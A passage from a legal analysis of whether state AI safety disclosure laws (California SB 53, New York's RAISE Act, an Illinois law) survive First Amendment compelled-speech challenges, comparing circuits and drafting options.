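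The threshold version would probably survive under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in the buyback case, because the company reports a decision and its reason for it. The Ninth Circuit is harder to predict. A judge there would uphold the duty if they stressed that the company chose its own threshold, but might not if they stressed that it did so only because the state required it to explain how it sets thresholds for risks the state had selected.

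SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and their results but not a probability, so a developer could reasonably comply by publishing versions (c) and (d). California's lawyers would be wise to make this point to the court early, because a federal judge may accept a state's narrower reading of its own law if the wording allows it. That reading would also limit what the state could later demand from a developer that published only those versions.

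### Where the comparison with securities law breaks down

The natural audience for a securities filing is investors, whose interest connects it to a transaction. The reports required by the AI laws are meant for everybody, and the laws' sponsors said little about customers in the statutory findings. California's findings mention consumer protection and competition once each, and otherwise stress public trust and informing the government. They don't describe a customer, such as a hospital or bank, comparing models before buying one. To treat the reports as commercial speech, a court would have to find a connection to a transaction in the reports themselves.

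The link to investors may be easier to prove. Anthropic now has publicly traded shares, and a safety report showing that its model could help a terrorist bears on the company's exposure to lawsuits and regulation. The Ninth Circuit reasoned the same way about emissions. An investor who relied on a misleading safety report when buying the shares might also have a claim against the company under Rule 10b-5, wherever it published the report.

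The people most at risk, however, are not the developer's customers. A customer who uses a model to write software may not care whether it could help someone else spread a virus. The state has a stronger reason to act when the people at risk cannot protect themselves by choosing another product. But the claim that the report is commercial speech is weaker, because it depends on what the information means to buyers or investors.

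Environmental law is a closer comparison than securities law on this point. Since the late 1980s, federal law has made factories report the toxic chemicals they release, mainly for the benefit of people who live nearby. Another federal program makes chemical plants model their worst possible accident and estimate how many people live within reach of it. That is a prediction of harm to third parties, although it follows a government formula and assumes the accident happens. In 1999 Congress restricted public access to the results because it feared terrorists would use them. These programs suggest that mandatory hazard analysis is an ordinary part of safety regulation, but they do not prove that it would survive the Ninth Circuit's current approach.

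Some AI reports are confidential. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from its public records law. New York does too, though its exemption for the summaries appears to cite the wrong section of the act. Confidentiality lightens the developer's burden, because the developer does not have to criticize itself in front of its customers. But it also removes the audience of customers and investors whose interest might make the report commercial speech. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the children's design code reports even though they were confidential.

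California could try to distinguish that case by arguing that officials need the information to prepare for emergencies and that no outsider can see how a developer uses a model internally. The D.C. Circuit's approach in Full Value Advisors would support that argument, but it does not bind judges in California.

### Three states, three circuits

If each law were challenged in its own state's federal courts, the appeals would go to different circuits. California's law would face the least favorable court, the Ninth Circuit, because of its rulings on SB 261, social media reports and the children's design code.

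A challenge to New York's law would go to the Second Circuit, which has been more willing to uphold disclosure requirements. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law that made companies label lamps containing mercury and explain how to dispose of them. The labels were meant to keep mercury out of the environment, so they protected people who had not bought the lamps. The case would help a state defend a required report on harm to third parties, but the presence of mercury is a much simpler fact than a model's potential to help an attacker.

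Federal appeals over Illinois's law would go to the Seventh Circuit. In 2006 that court struck down an Illinois requirement that shops put a sticker reading "18" on video games the law defined as sexually explicit. The court refused to apply *Zauderer* because it considered the sticker's message subjective and controversial. The decision suggests that a requirement like the danger label would be vulnerable, but it gives less guidance on test results or confidential reports.

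Because the three laws are so similar, conflicting rulings on them would be unusually clear, which would give the Supreme Court a good reason to take a case. Until the Court ruled, a developer might gain little from winning in only one state. If California could not enforce its duty to publish but New York could, a developer covered by both laws would still have to post its report on a public website, where Californians could read it.

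Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain severability clauses, which tell courts to keep the rest of the law if they strike down one part. A judge could therefore reject the risk assessment summary and leave the incident reports and the framework duty in force. After the ruling on SB 261, though, a state should not assume that a judge will separate facts from opinions within a single report.

### What lawyers advise, and what it costs

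Sokhansanj and Arnold wrote before the climate ruling, but their drafting advice fits it well. They suggest that legislators ask for facts rather than judgments, connect disclosures to AI products and how people develop or use them, and avoid requiring companies to adopt the government's position on a contested issue. The connection to a product is strongest when the information could help a user evaluate a model.

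Following this advice, legislators would replace "assessments of catastrophic risks" in SB 53 with a list. The developer would report which dangerous capabilities it had and had not tested for, how it ran the tests, the results, which of its own thresholds applied and what it decided. Legislators could also add findings on how hospitals, insurers and investors would use this information, because the present findings leave the state's lawyers to explain those uses.

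Such a report could comply fully and still tell the public very little. Most people cannot tell whether 46 percent of the steps in a virus experiment is alarming. A developer could choose easy tests, or set its threshold just above the result it expected. The approach also works badly for dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure, such as a model escaping its developer's control. For those, an honest account of what the company's experts fear might be more useful than any test score, but it is also the disclosure a court is most likely to call a compelled opinion.

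The studies of risk factors weaken the objection somewhat, since investors responded more to specific warnings. An expert reader would usually learn more from a table of test results than from a paragraph saying that advanced AI could endanger humanity, and could explain the results to others.

A state can recover some of what it loses by having someone other than the developer make the judgment. Illinois could ask the auditors, whose present job is to check compliance and controls, to comment on the quality of a developer's tests. A state agency could collect the test results and publish its own forecast without compelling the developer to endorse it. The agency would need staff who understand the models, and it would have to accept responsibility for a forecast that could be badly wrong.
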